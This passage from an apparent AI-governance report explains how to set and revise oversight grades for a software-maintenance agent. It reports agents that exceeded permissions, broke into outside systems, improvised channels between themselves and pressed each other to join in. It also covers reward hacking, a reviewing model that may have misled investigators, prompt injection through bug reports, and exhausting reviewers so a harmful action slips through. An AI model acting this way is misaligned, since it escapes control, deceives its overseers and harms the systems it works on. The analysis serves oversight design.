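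Contact with other agents was a separate influence on behaviour. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and some had learned during training to improvise communication channels when they didn't have the tool. In the attack, one agent acknowledged that breaking into outside systems was beyond its scope, but continued after noting that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

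A new model version can change all of these rates at once. The Longterm Wiki cites work in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. This narrow training produced misaligned behaviour on a broad range of subjects, about 20% of the time in GPT-4o and about 50% in the later GPT-4.1. A supplier that improves an agent's coding could therefore unintentionally change its behaviour in other areas.

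To notice such changes, the company needs to record not only when the agent oversteps but also the conditions of each task in deployment: how long it ran, which tools and instructions the agent had, whether anybody answered the agent's questions, and which model version did the work. The company can then look for combinations of conditions that its tests never covered. It should also rerun a fixed set of tests on every new version, including some long tasks and some that the agent cannot finish by permitted means.

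### When an outsider gives the instructions

Anyone who can file a bug report can hide instructions in it for the maintenance agent, a technique known as prompt injection.

When an attacker can plant instructions in the reports an agent reads, how often the agent oversteps depends on the attacker as well as on the agent's own tendency. Suppose the agent obeys a planted instruction only 2% of the time. If an attacker files 100 reports that each contain one, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The attacker chooses how many reports to file and can improve the wording after each failure. Neither the 2% rate nor the number of attempts can be estimated from ordinary tasks, in which nobody is attacking.

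In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' messages to one another had an effect similar to planted instructions, though nobody had planted any. METR says agents may have taken requests and assignments on the board as instructions. In its analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack, 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labour among their reasons. One agent was reluctant to sacrifice its own task for an experiment, but apparently agreed after another agent pressed it to honour its commitment. OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist manipulation through unverified channels.

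The maintenance agent's manager can detect steering by keeping the text the agent read before each overstep. If several oversteps followed reports from the same account, that would be a strong sign of steering. Testers can also plant harmless instructions and count how often the agent obeys them, though a real attacker may find more effective wording.

Checking that the agent finished its task isn't enough. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a planted instruction can change the steps an agent takes or move private data between applications, even if the final screen looks right. They suggest that a separate checker may need direct access to the system's authoritative records. Where strangers can write to the agent and the possible harm is serious, the company would do better to assume that an attack will eventually succeed and limit what the agent can access.

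### When supervision hides the behaviour

Shi and DiFranzo describe a "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent becomes more useful as people stop inspecting each step, but accountability then depends more on the permissions, records, checks and means of repair that replace inspection. They drew their evidence from public documents and did not run agents with and without human approval, so they have not shown how much behaviour changes when approval ends.

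Still, there is good reason to expect a record made under close approval to be a poor guide to how the agent will behave without approval. A clean record is mainly evidence that the approval step worked, though refusals can be used to make a rough forecast. Suppose the maintenance agent asks to merge 3,000 changes under G4 and engineers refuse 60. If the company then lets the agent merge without approval and it proposes the same kinds of change, about 2% of its merges will be changes an engineer would have refused.

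Approval also removes a source of pressure, because an agent that can always get an answer has little reason to look for a stored key. Its record therefore contains few situations in which it might use one. The agent may also behave better when it recognises that it is closely supervised, as it may when it recognises a test.

Approval may also come too late to cover everything an agent does. Shi and DiFranzo note that people often review a coding agent's work when it proposes a change. By then, the agent's tests may have called an outside service, or one of its commands may have exposed a password. Neither would show up in a long history of approved merges.

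The company should therefore record what the engineers corrected before approving a change, as well as the refused and blocked attempts. It can then stop requiring approval for a small random sample of tasks whose effects are easy to reverse, have somebody check the results afterwards, and compare them with results from tasks that still need approval.

The checker must be sufficiently independent, but few published designs clearly show that it is. Shi and DiFranzo found clear evidence of an independent checker in only 4 of 63 documents. METR faced this problem when it had too many records to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. Sol's analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had sometimes misled the investigators.

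### How much warning there had been

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, titled her personal account of the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If people who study these systems closely did not expect the attack, one could conclude that propensity evidence is of little use. The models' developer had far more of this evidence than any ordinary company will have, yet it restarted the evaluations on 7 July, days before the breach.

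But earlier tests had revealed a closely related tendency, reward hacking, which means earning a good score by a route that the people who set the task did not intend. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarises a METR report from May that documented 44 incidents of agents overreaching, deceiving their operators or both. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating. In June METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. Before Sol's general release, Mowshowitz noted its "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions" in *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the model's system card.

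In May, OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same kind of activity, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI later reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had increased during training. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems had also increased in a run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

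These warnings correctly predicted that agents unable to finish a task properly would look for another way, but they were much less informative about the scale of this behaviour. METR's June tests covered Sol, which accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack, and none of the warnings predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves. The warnings also did not help identify a dangerous model, since OpenAI says that all current frontier language models engage in reward hacking, and a warning that applies to every model is easy to ignore.

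The incident mainly discredits one use of propensity evidence, treating a low rate of misbehaviour in one setting as a forecast for another. Observed misbehaviour was more useful. It didn't predict the size of the attack, but it was a sound reason not to leave persistent agents with impossible tasks and a shared service they could misuse. A manager can reasonably give more weight to two oversteps in a test than to 998 tasks without one.

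METR's investigation leaves part of this question open. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a root cause investigation should answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The scope agreed with OpenAI did not cover these two questions or whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. One reader, commenting on the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive". The investigators also could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away.

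### What happens to capability evidence

Changed conditions weaken capability evidence too. METR judged that the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some of the agents' experiments required one agent to risk its own task so that others could learn from the result. Testing one agent at a time would have underestimated what the group could do. Contact with other agents is therefore as good a reason to retest the maintenance agent's capability as a new tool or model.

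Evaluation awareness weakens capability evidence less than propensity evidence. A model that recognises a capability test might fail on purpose, but if it succeeds, it was still able to do the task.

Planted instructions hardly affect capability evidence, because testers already push the agent to overstep. The 14 successes in 20 are therefore a better guide to what an attacker might achieve through a bug report than the two oversteps in 1,000. The attacker may still know something the testers did not, such as the location of another key.

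Supervision during a capability test can distort the result. An approval step can hide an ability by blocking the last action, and an engineer's corrections can help an agent do something it could not have done alone. Testers can avoid both problems by letting the agent work unaided in an isolated copy of the company's systems.

Cheating can make a capability measurement unreliable. METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

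## Setting the grade and revising it

The manager of the invented maintenance agent must set one oversight grade from two results. The agent succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts to break the rules under pressure, and it overstepped twice in 1,000 ordinary tasks. The manager could base the grade on the agent's capability, its observed behaviour or the harm to expect from it. The manager could also set a starting grade from capability and the worst possible consequence, then lower it by a limited amount if the agent behaves well.

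Suppose the company wants to use the agent in two places. One is its staff website, where an engineer can undo any overstep within an hour or two. The other is its order system, where merged code goes live at once and a bad merge could permanently destroy production data, the live records the business depends on. The agent, the test results, the stored key and the 500 tasks a day are the same in both. Engineers still decide which of the agent's proposals to merge. The grade covers everything else the agent does outside its working copy, including anything it does with the key.

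### Grading by capability

Under this rule, the agent gets G4 (prior approval of each consequential action) if it can complete an overstep, and G1 (a review of the logs afterwards) if it cannot. It has completed 14 oversteps, so it gets G4 both on the website and in the order system. The control categories of MIL-STD-882E work in a similar way, though engineers combine them with the severity of the possible accident.

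The rule makes most sense for a company that cannot predict the conditions its agent will meet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They treat propensity as something an agent has under particular deployment conditions. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can reproduce those conditions in a test. If other organisations' agents take part, it has to simulate those agents or arrange joint tests, and the simulation may be wrong. On the open internet, an agent might meet an unlimited and changing range of other agents, so old test results become outdated. The less a deployer knows about operating conditions, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability.

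The maintenance agent falls between Reid and colleagues' cases, because the company controls the agent's tools and instructions but strangers can file the bug reports it reads. Reid and colleagues' argument implies that the manager can rely more on the agent's past behaviour when the company's own engineers start a task than when a stranger's report prompts it.

Relying on capability evidence instead doesn't remove the problem of changing conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that tools added later leave earlier findings incomplete. A failed attempt also proves less than a success, so capability evidence is a much better basis for imposing G4 than for granting G1.

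The main objection is that capability is a poor guide to how well an agent works. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) found that an agent's context, the material it works from, affected how often it produced defects far more than whether the agent was strong or mid-level. Strong agents produced defects in 48.98% of turns in the baseline setting and 0.84% after developers had engineered the context. For mid-level agents, the rates were 49.79% and 0.54%.

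A defender of the rule can answer that a defect is not an overstep. Good context helps an agent do its permitted work, but one careless edit to the instructions could remove that context and leave the agent still able to merge. This answer is fair for rare, severe harms but weak for the staff website, where G4 would use up reviewers' attention on mistakes that an engineer could simply undo.

### What constant approval does to reviewers

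Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed a coding agent's commands one at a time. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

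Anthropic was testing its own product. People in a practice environment also have less reason to be careful than engineers protecting their own systems, so the catch rate in a careful company may well be higher. But the fall from 17% to 5% happened within the same artificial setting, so the setting alone does not explain it. In real use, people approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Apparently they do read a request when it comes less often and contains more information.

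Records of real code reviews support the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments they wrote on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The study cannot establish the cause, because it had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

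In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates how reviewer fatigue could affect safety. In one version, a guard program sends an agent's riskier actions to a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 50 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When the guard sends every action for review, 39% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 22% when it sends 72% of all actions. Turan assumed the reviewer's decline, so the simulation is evidence that requiring more approval could make a system less safe under plausible conditions, but a study of real reviewers would have to confirm it.

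An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one harmful action under many harmless requests. In Turan's simulation, an attack using 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that escalated most routine actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers in this way.

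Some people also avoid the burden of reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had let the agent's actions through automatically. People who keep reviewing may get worse at it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from decades of research on automation that people who mostly supervise lose the skill and awareness they need to step in.

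A needlessly strict grade therefore reduces safety as well as wasting time. At 500 tasks a day, G4 could produce hundreds of requests, and a tired reviewer might approve a dangerous one. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum review load for each person and planting known errors among the requests to see how many the reviewers catch. The manager needs to know that catch rate before assuming that G4 is safest. Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, which is sensible if there are few enough to read properly.

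### Grading by observed behaviour

The manager could instead set thresholds for the upper bound on the agent's overstep rate. Suppose the company assigns G1 if the bound is below 0.1% of tasks, G2 (sampled monitoring) if it is below 1%, G3 (live monitoring with power to stop) if it is below 10%, and G4 otherwise. The agent's bound is 0.63%, so it gets G2 in both places.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a version of this rule for agents that repair computer networks. An agent gets more freedom by keeping its performance above set thresholds for a minimum period, and one of the measures is how often people override its decisions. If the agent fails too often on one category of incident, the system automatically reduces the agent's freedom for that category. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar rule for coding agents, in which an agent's scores on a fixed set of tests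 determine how much freedom it has for each class of task.

This approach is attractive because an agent benefits from behaving well. The manager can also distinguish between agents that have all passed the capability test, and give less attention to those that seldom overstep.

The measures can mislead, though. A falling override rate may mean that the agent has improved or that its reviewers have stopped checking its work. In Yu and colleagues' data, requests for changes fell from 11.2% in the first tenth of reviews to 5.6% in the last, while comments on the code became rarer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure. It warns that this matters for any system that uses past approvals to adjust future permissions. A single test score can also mislead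 because, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object, it depends on the mix of situations in the test.

Planted errors and separate rates for each condition would answer much of this criticism, but the rule would still ignore consequences, however accurate the measurements were. The agent gets G2 in the order system, where one overstep could destroy production data, because it seems to overstep no more often there than on the website.

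### Grading by expected harm

Expected harm combines how often the agent oversteps with how much damage an overstep does:

expected harm per day = overstep rate × tasks per day × average cost of an overstep

The upper bound on the agent's rate allows about three oversteps a day. Suppose each overstep on the website takes $200 of an engineer's time to undo. The expected harm is then $600 a day. Suppose also that one overstep in 1,000 in the order system destroys data worth $5 million. The average cost per overstep is then $5,000, and the expected harm is $15,000 a day.

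Each grade costs something to run and prevents some of the harm. The manager adds the cost of supervision to the harm that remains and chooses the grade with the lowest total. These figures are invented too:

| Grade | Supervision per day | Share of harm prevented | Daily total, website | Daily total, order system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | $100 | 0% | $700 | $15,100 |
| G2 | $300 | 10% | $840 | $13,800 |
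| G3 | $800 | 80% | $920 | $3,800 |
| G4 | $2,500 | 95% | $2,530 | $3,250 |

The agent gets G1 on the website and G4 in the order system. The rule is arguably the most rational of the four, because it compares the cost of supervision directly with the harm that supervision prevents.

Turan uses the same principle to decide which single actions a guard should pass to a reviewer. This report extends it to an agent's overall grade for this example. Turan's scoring gives a 50-point penalty for letting through an action that the guard should have blocked, and a one-point penalty for sending the reviewer a safe one. At that ratio, escalating almost everything produced the lowest total penalty. Turan acknowledges that the ratio was a choice and that a less extreme one would give a different answer.

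The manager's result is just as sensitive. If the manager used the best estimate of one overstep a day instead of the upper bound, the agent would get G3 in the order system. Reviewers' attention matters even more. G4 is better than G3 there only if reviewers prevent at least 91% of the harm. If they prevented 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, G4 would cost $15,460 a day, more than reviewing the logs afterwards would.

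A supporter of this rule would reply that the other rules rest on similar but unstated guesses. Once the manager has written the numbers down, anyone can see which ones the grade depends on. This reply is good for ordinary losses but less convincing for a loss that would ruin the company, because an average treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $5,000.

### A starting grade that good behaviour can lower

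For this rule, suppose the company fixes the starting grade as follows:

- G4 if the agent can complete an overstep that nobody could undo
- G3 if it can complete only oversteps that people could undo
- G2 if testers find no overstep that it can complete

Evidence of good behaviour may lower the starting grade by at most one step, and only if the upper bound on the agent's rate of oversteps is below a limit that depends on the worst consequence. The company sets this limit at one overstep a week on the website and one a year in the order system.

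The agent starts at G3 on the website and G4 in the order system. Its upper bound of three oversteps a day is far above both limits, so it keeps these grades for now.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) comes close to this rule. It describes four levels of trust for company agents. At the lowest, the agent only drafts actions. At the other three, a person approves each draft (as in G4), people check a sample of completed actions (G2), or they audit the work afterwards (G1). Only a person can give an agent more freedom, but a fixed program may reduce it after a severe failure. Legal commitments, refunds above a threshold and hiring decisions stay under control however much trust the agent has earned elsewhere. The paper doesn't specify how other results should change the level, so the one-step limit and the weekly and yearly limits are this report's own constructions.

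The best argument for the rule is that a single success shows the agent can do something, while tasks in which it doesn't do it only limit how often it might. It therefore seems reasonable to set the grade mostly by capability and adjust it according to observed behaviour.

The one-step limit is arguably arbitrary. An agent that never oversteps could stay under closer supervision than it needs for years, and its reviewers would grow careless in the meantime. The company can reduce this problem by changing what the agent has access to, which changes the starting grade, or by grading types of action separately. In *The Agentic Company OS*, a sales agent may assess potential customers freely but only draft terms in a contract negotiation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, likewise suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring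 approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. In the order system, the company could require approval only for actions that might touch production data. If there were five a day, someone could read each one carefully.

### The four rules compared

Now suppose that the company removes the key from the configuration file and confirms that the agent's own account has no right to merge. It repeats the capability test, and the agent succeeds in none of 20 attempts. The grades before and after are:

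| Rule | Website, key present | Order system, key present | Website, key removed | Order system, key removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | G4 | G4 | G1 | G1 |
| Observed behaviour | G2 | G2 | G2 | G2 |
| Expected harm | G1 | G4 | G1 | G1 |
| Starting grade with limited reduction | G3 | G4 | G2 | G2 |

With the key present, the four rules give four different grades for the website. For the order system, every rule except observed behaviour gives G4. The choice of rule therefore matters most where mistakes do little harm. Where a mistake could be disastrous, several rules give G4, so the manager need not decide which of them is right.

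Removing the key leaves all the grades at G1 or G2, although nobody has learned anything new about the agent's behaviour, and it may be just as ready to use a stored key as before. The capability rule now gives G1 because the agent can no longer complete an overstep. If a forgotten key still lets 1% of the former oversteps succeed, the expected harm falls to $6 a day on the website and $150 a day in the order system, and G1 is the cheapest grade for both. The starting grade falls only to G2, because the testers may have missed a key. Under the behaviour rule, the grade stays at G2 until somebody measures the agent's behaviour again, even though removing the key has reduced the harm the agent can do.

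A manager who can remove the access should therefore do that before arguing about rules. Engineers' decisions on merges also become more meaningful once the agent cannot bypass them.

### Lowering the grade

Sometimes a company cannot remove the access. Suppose an older program has to read the key from that file, so the website agent stays at G3, and the manager wants to know whether it could qualify for G2. The 1,000-task test cannot settle this. Neither can a clean record under G3, because live monitoring may have stopped the oversteps. The manager needs to see how the agent behaves under less supervision.

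The company can run a trial in five steps:

1. Write down the grade it hopes to reach, the bound the agent must meet and the number of opportunities to observe.
2. Choose tasks at random from those whose effects people can undo, and run them under G2.
3. Have somebody independent check the results and logs of all these tasks afterwards.
4. Count only the tasks that gave the agent an opportunity to overstep.
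5. Ask a named person to approve the lower grade if the agent meets the bound.

In 40 of the 1,000 test tasks, the agent could reach a working key, so it should get about 20 such opportunities a day, or 140 a week. To stay below one overstep a week, it must use the key in fewer than one in 140 of them. To show this with 95% confidence, we need about 420 opportunities without an overstep, which takes 42 days if half the tasks run under G2. The agent overstepped in about one in 20 opportunities during the test, and at that rate it would almost certainly fail the trial.

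The company has to fix the bound and the number of opportunities beforehand because a manager could otherwise wait for a lucky streak. An agent that oversteps at a rate of one in 140 opportunities has only about a 5% chance of completing 420 without an overstep. But if the manager restarts the count after every overstep, the same agent will eventually reach 420 in a row, after an average of about 2,700 opportunities, or 270 days of the trial. The company could choose a more forgiving plan that supports the same bound, such as 664 opportunities with no more than one overstep, but it should choose that plan at the outset, not after seeing an overstep.

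The same method is impractical for the order system. A limit of one overstep a year means one in 7,300 opportunities. To support that limit, the company would need about 21,900 opportunities without an overstep, which would take six years at ten a day. It also should not run such a trial on tasks where a single overstep could destroy data. In practice, the agent can get a lower grade on this system only if the company changes what the agent can reach or makes the damage reversible, for example by keeping backups that the agent cannot alter.

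Reid and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which organisations might assess an agent like an apprentice, gathering evidence of its fitness over time. They caution that the comparison is limited because an organisation cannot punish an AI system or make it answer for its actions. The company cannot assume that its agent has something to lose by betraying its trust, as a trusted apprentice does.

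### Raising the grade

Three events should raise the grade at once:

- **An overstep.** The company returns the agent to its starting grade for that type of action, or goes one grade higher if it is already there, until somebody has found the cause.
- **A new tool or credential.** The company treats the agent as able to misuse it until a new capability test shows otherwise. If the tool could cause damage that nobody can undo, the starting grade becomes G4.
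- **A new model version.** The old record describes a different agent, so any reduction lapses until the company has repeated its tests.

*Soei* includes automatic demotion of this kind, for example if a model upgrade pushes one of its measures past a threshold. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) applies the same asymmetry to each of an agent's skills. More freedom requires evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person, but the system withdraws freedom automatically if quality falls.

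Part of the reason for treating raising a grade differently from lowering it is that a wrong reduction can do more harm. A needless increase takes up time and some of the reviewers' attention, whereas a wrong reduction may lose the company data that it cannot recover.

An overstep is also much stronger evidence than a clean opportunity. Suppose the manager is unsure whether the agent oversteps in one opportunity in 100 or one in 1,000. An overstep is ten times as likely at the higher rate, but a clean opportunity is almost equally likely at either rate (99% and 99.9%). It takes about 254 clean opportunities to offset one overstep. The manager can therefore be justified in raising the grade after one overstep, but not in lowering it after one clean opportunity.

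A company that raises grades easily and lowers them slowly will drift towards G4 everywhere, which would wear out its reviewers. It can limit this by raising the grade only for the type of action involved and by setting a review date for every increase. For example, if the agent merged a spelling correction to the website, the company has good reason to watch the agent's merges, but not to require approval for every test it runs.

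### Authority that follows current evidence

A grade that somebody reviews once a month can be out of date for most of the month. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposed in November that a control system should recalculate an agent's authority whenever something relevant changes. The person or organisation responsible first declares a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do. The system then works out how much of that ceiling the current evidence justifies:

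current authority = F(ceiling, current state, applicable evidence, supported claims, policy)

Current authority can shrink or recover but never exceed the ceiling. Shajari calls it "effective authority", a term used in a different sense for the maintenance agent. Besides a list of permitted actions, it can include spending limits, permission to delegate and the approvals the agent needs, so changing it can also change oversight.

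In the calculation, evidence can support a claim such as "this agent stays within its limits" only if it is both valid and applicable. A test report is valid if it is authentic and still in date. It is applicable only if the agent's present circumstances match the test conditions. The policy determines how much authority the agent receives for each supported claim.

In Shajari's main example, testers evaluated a trading agent under certain assumptions about how much prices move and how easily it can buy and sell. A severe market disruption then breaks those assumptions. The agent has not changed and the test report is still valid, but the report does not apply to the new conditions. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for each trade or restrict it to making recommendations.

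Another difficulty arises when an agent's authority shrinks while an approved order is still waiting in a queue. Shajari's system numbers each state of the agent's authority and attaches the current number to every approval. If an order carries number 41 and the current number is 42, the last checkpoint rejects it, and the agent has to request approval again.

The maintenance agent's ceiling might allow it to propose changes to the website and merge routine repairs. The evidence for letting it merge would come from a trial of a particular model version with a particular list of tools. If an engineer connected a new deployment tool, that evidence would no longer apply. The agent could then only propose changes until someone repeated the tests, and the system would reject any merge still in the queue.

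Many parts of the proposal are not new, as Shajari acknowledges. Earned Authority, a scheme by Zhang and Zhang, also sets a fixed ceiling on authority, lets authority shrink freely and requires specified evidence before it grows. Shajari's main addition is to track which evidence supports the current level of authority and whether that evidence still applies.

Shajari tested a prototype in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and it rejected outdated orders. The results support one implementation in trading, and Shajari does not claim they show that it prevents harm in other fields.

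The approach also works only if the system detects the change. It would respond to a new tool that an engineer had registered, but not to a forgotten key that nobody had listed. The policy still has to specify how much evidence is enough, and the manager would still need a rule for setting the grade. The system would apply that rule faster and more consistently than a monthly meeting would.

### What the grading record should contain

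Somebody who did not set the grade should be able to check it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight that looks for patterns and redesigns the system, and compliance oversight that enforces rules and contracts. A grading record should therefore name the people who do each of these jobs, and it should show that they have the power to act. A reviewer should find:

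- the model version, the software around it and its standing instructions
- the agent's granted authority, in enough detail to decide whether an action was an overstep
- the tools and credentials it can reach, and the date of the last search for others
- the capability results for each type of overstep, with the number of attempts, the help the testers gave and the reasons for any failures
- the oversteps and opportunities counted in each condition, with upper bounds and any signs that the agent recognised a test
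- the worst consequence of each type of overstep, and who has checked that people can undo it
- the rule that produced the grade, with its thresholds and the date on which the company fixed them
- the number of requests each human reviewer handles, and the share of planted errors they catch
- every attempt to earn a lower grade, including the failures
- the events that raise the grade, and the date on which it expires
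- the person who approved the grade, and anyone who disagreed

The record should include the failed attempts because a successful trial is much weaker evidence if it came after four failures. The company also has to keep the record where the agent cannot change it. *The Agentic Company OS* stores each trust level in a version-controlled file, so every change leaves an entry that auditors can inspect, and it does not let agents write to the fields that set their own trust. The maintenance agent routinely edits files, so its company would need the same restriction.
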